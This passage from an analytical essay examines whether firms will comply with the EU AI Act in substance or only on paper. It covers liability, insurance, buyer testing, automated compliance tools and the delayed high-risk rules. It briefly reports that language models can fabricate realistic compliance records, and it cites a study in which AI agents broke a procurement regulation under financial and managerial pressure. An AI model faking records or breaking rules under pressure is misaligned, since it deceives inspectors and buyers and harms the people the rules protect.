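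Liability could correct this by making the firm pay for harm to outsiders. The appeal, as O'Keefe and Frazier describe it, is that a company that expects to pay for damage will look for the most effective way to prevent it, without an official having to tell it how. In the invented example, with a 2% chance of inspection, complying in substance becomes cheaper than complying only on paper when a fault costs the firm about €5.3 million instead of €1 million. A lawsuit by thousands of applicants could cost the firm that much, but a lawsuit by a single rejected applicant rarely could.

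Courts may also accept paperwork as evidence of compliance, as American judges increasingly did with employers' antidiscrimination policies. If European courts treat a complete risk file the same way, more lawsuits will lead firms to add more documentation to their files.

Insurers could in theory do an inspector's job by charging Birch more than Alder, but they would need to know which firm is riskier. If rejected mothers never sue, insurers have no record of losses to judge by. An insurer without those records will probably send a questionnaire, which Birch can fill in just as well as Alder can. O'Keefe and Frazier point to a 2025 paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which draws on experience with cybersecurity to set out the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance.

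Large buyers are more promising because they can test a product before they pay for it. Suppose a supermarket chain is worth €500,000 in profit to a screening company and runs paired CVs through every product it considers. If a biased tool has an even chance of failing, the company's expected loss is €250,000, more than the €170,000 in extra cost. That one customer would give the company a stronger incentive than the authority does in the example. Most buyers ask for a certificate instead, and a small employer has neither the staff nor the bargaining power to ask for more. If buyers who test become common by 2028, the forecast for documentation is the most likely to be wrong.

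Model providers can put more pressure on these firms than any insurer can. A company whose only product runs on a rented model could collapse if the provider closed its account. Providers will probably use this power against customers who cause scandals. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the Act has banned systems built to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and no large provider wants a customer that makes them. It is much harder for a provider to notice a ranking tool that disadvantages mothers returning to work, and the tool's maker is a reliable paying customer. Breaches of policy were common even among popular products in OpenAI's store for custom chatbots, which suggests that providers don't check very carefully.

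### When AI does the compliance work

Another objection is that the model's costs are out of date, because AI can now do much of the work. O'Keefe and Frazier call this automated compliance. They say it suits tasks such as testing a system for weaknesses, tracking changes in the law, turning legal requirements into internal procedures, filing reports, training staff and corresponding with regulators. They were writing mostly about future systems in January 2026, but companies were already selling tools for several of these tasks.

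They also identify compliance burdens that automation will not remove. Some tests need human participants, and if a rule makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, better software won't shorten the wait. The authors generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, and they see automation as a way to soften that disagreement.

Cheap automation could favour either paper or substance, depending on which costs it cuts. Take the invented example again, with a 2% chance of inspection and a 20% chance that inspectors see through paper:

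| | Cost of paper | Cost of substance | Expected total, paper | Expected total, substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | €30,000 | €200,000 | €92,000 | €220,000 |
| AI writes the documents | €3,000 | €200,000 | €65,000 | €220,000 |
| AI also runs the tests | €3,000 | €120,000 | €65,000 | €140,000 |
| AI also repairs the product | €3,000 | €40,000 | €65,000 | €60,000 |

If AI only writes documents, firms that used to ignore the rule will start producing compliance documents. Ignoring the rule would then save money only if the authority inspects fewer than one firm in 800, compared with one in 80 before. To outsiders, compliance would appear to rise sharply, but the products would stay the same. Firms comply in substance only in the last row, where AI has brought the cost of doing so to within €42,000 of the cost of producing the documents.

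Automation will probably help most with faults in software and least with human oversight, which is expensive because it uses people's time. Some software faults are already cheap to fix. An AI agent could run ten thousand paired CVs through the screening assistant, find the penalty for career gaps, rewrite the instructions that cause it and test the result, all overnight. But it can't make a sales director accept a three-week delay or a recruiter spend five minutes on each application.

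AI also makes it easier to fake convincing compliance records. A record of a failed test and its repair is good evidence that a firm did the work only while such records are tedious to invent. A language model could write a year of them in a few minutes, with realistic details such as typing errors. Inspectors and buyers will have to rely less on records and more on repeating the tests themselves.

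Automated checks can also be wrong. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose software in which an "Inspector" looks for breaches and a "Mechanic" repairs them, in a loop that runs until the Inspector finds none. They cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, so firms have a motive to buy such a tool. The Mechanic edits data and models as well as documents, so the tool is meant to fix the system itself and not only its paperwork. But the Inspector needs complete and current information, some of which comes from unverified suppliers. If it misses a breach, it marks a faulty system as compliant and the repairs stop. Marino and Lane regard this as the most serious kind of error, and they say that how to verify a supplier's information without direct access to it is still an open problem.

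An AI agent may also give way to the same pressures as a human compliance officer. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models make purchases under an environmental regulation. Suppliers with the required certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance rates differed by up to 46 percentage points, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted where a model would fail. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and news of how peers had fared each caused large failures. Checking a risk file is a different task from buying supplies, but a firm that tells its compliance agent to get everything approved by Friday should expect some of the same behaviour.

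O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that firms which properly use an approved compliance tool could receive fewer inspections, or a presumption in court that they complied. They would deny this protection to firms that give the tool misleading information. But if the tool tests the wrong thing, many firms could miss the same problem while gaining a legal defence and facing fewer inspections. A safer version would protect only firms whose products also pass an occasional test that the tool's maker has not seen.

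Authorities can automate too, and in the long run this may matter more than what firms do. A 36-person unit can't read thousands of files, but with good software and legal access it could test thousands of products. That would raise both the chance that a firm is inspected and the chance that an inspection detects compliance that exists only on paper. In the model, real compliance is cheapest for firms when both chances are high. Firms will probably adopt these tools first because they can buy them immediately, while an authority needs a budget, a tender and a right of access. So the most likely effect by the end of 2028 is that more firms will have good-looking files and only a minority will have better products (confidence 70%). Paired tests on a random sample of hiring tools, run now and repeated in two years, could prove this wrong.

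### Firms that prepared early

The delay to the high-risk rules hurt the firms that had prepared for the original date. A company that spent €200,000 to be ready for August 2026 did so sixteen months before it had to. At 8% interest, that costs the company about €21,000, and it also has to keep its files current in the meantime. A competitor that did nothing saved the money and faced no penalty.

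Before the amendment passed, the news site 150sec reported that it would change "the tempo more than the checklist". Freshfields advises clients not to treat the extra time as an invitation to wait. That advice is reasonable for a company that needs to redesign its product, though law firms earn money when clients prepare. Waiting looks sensible for a company that only needs documentation, because the standards may change what the documents should contain and AI will make them cheaper to write. The delay therefore favours paperwork, which a firm can produce in the last few weeks, over substantive changes, which take longer.

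The deadline has also become less believable. Managers who have seen one postponement will allow for another, especially if standards are late again. Raposo doubts that the extra time will solve much, since a provider that couldn't comply for lack of a standard may still not have one when the new date arrives. The uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers and money to cope with it.

According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties should apply only after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, but the Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. O'Keefe and Frazier propose a similar "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect once software can handle compliance accurately and cheaply. In their example, a law on exporting dangerous models would take effect when a generally available tool could identify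 the models the law covers with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model.

Such a trigger would protect small firms from a rule they can't afford. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous products may arrive before the tools to check them. Firms that dislike a rule would also have a reason to argue that no tool is good enough. If a trigger depended only on the cost of writing documents, the rule would start just when documents became almost free to produce.

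Early preparation still has some value if it went beyond documents, because a company with real test results can show them to a buyer who asks. If a firm only bought documents in 2025, those documents are now out of date.

The exemption for systems already on the market creates a worse problem. If Alder and Birch both launch before December 2027, the high-risk rules won't cover either product until its design changes significantly. Suppose both companies learn in 2028 that their latest versions mark people down for career gaps, and only Alder fixes the fault. If the repair counts as a significant change, Alder takes on every high-risk duty while Birch stays exempt. Discrimination law still applies to both, but the exemption gives Birch another reason not to make the repair. The Commission could remove that reason by stating in its guidelines that a repair which only reduces bias is not a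 significant change, though it would then have to stop companies from describing whole new products as repairs.
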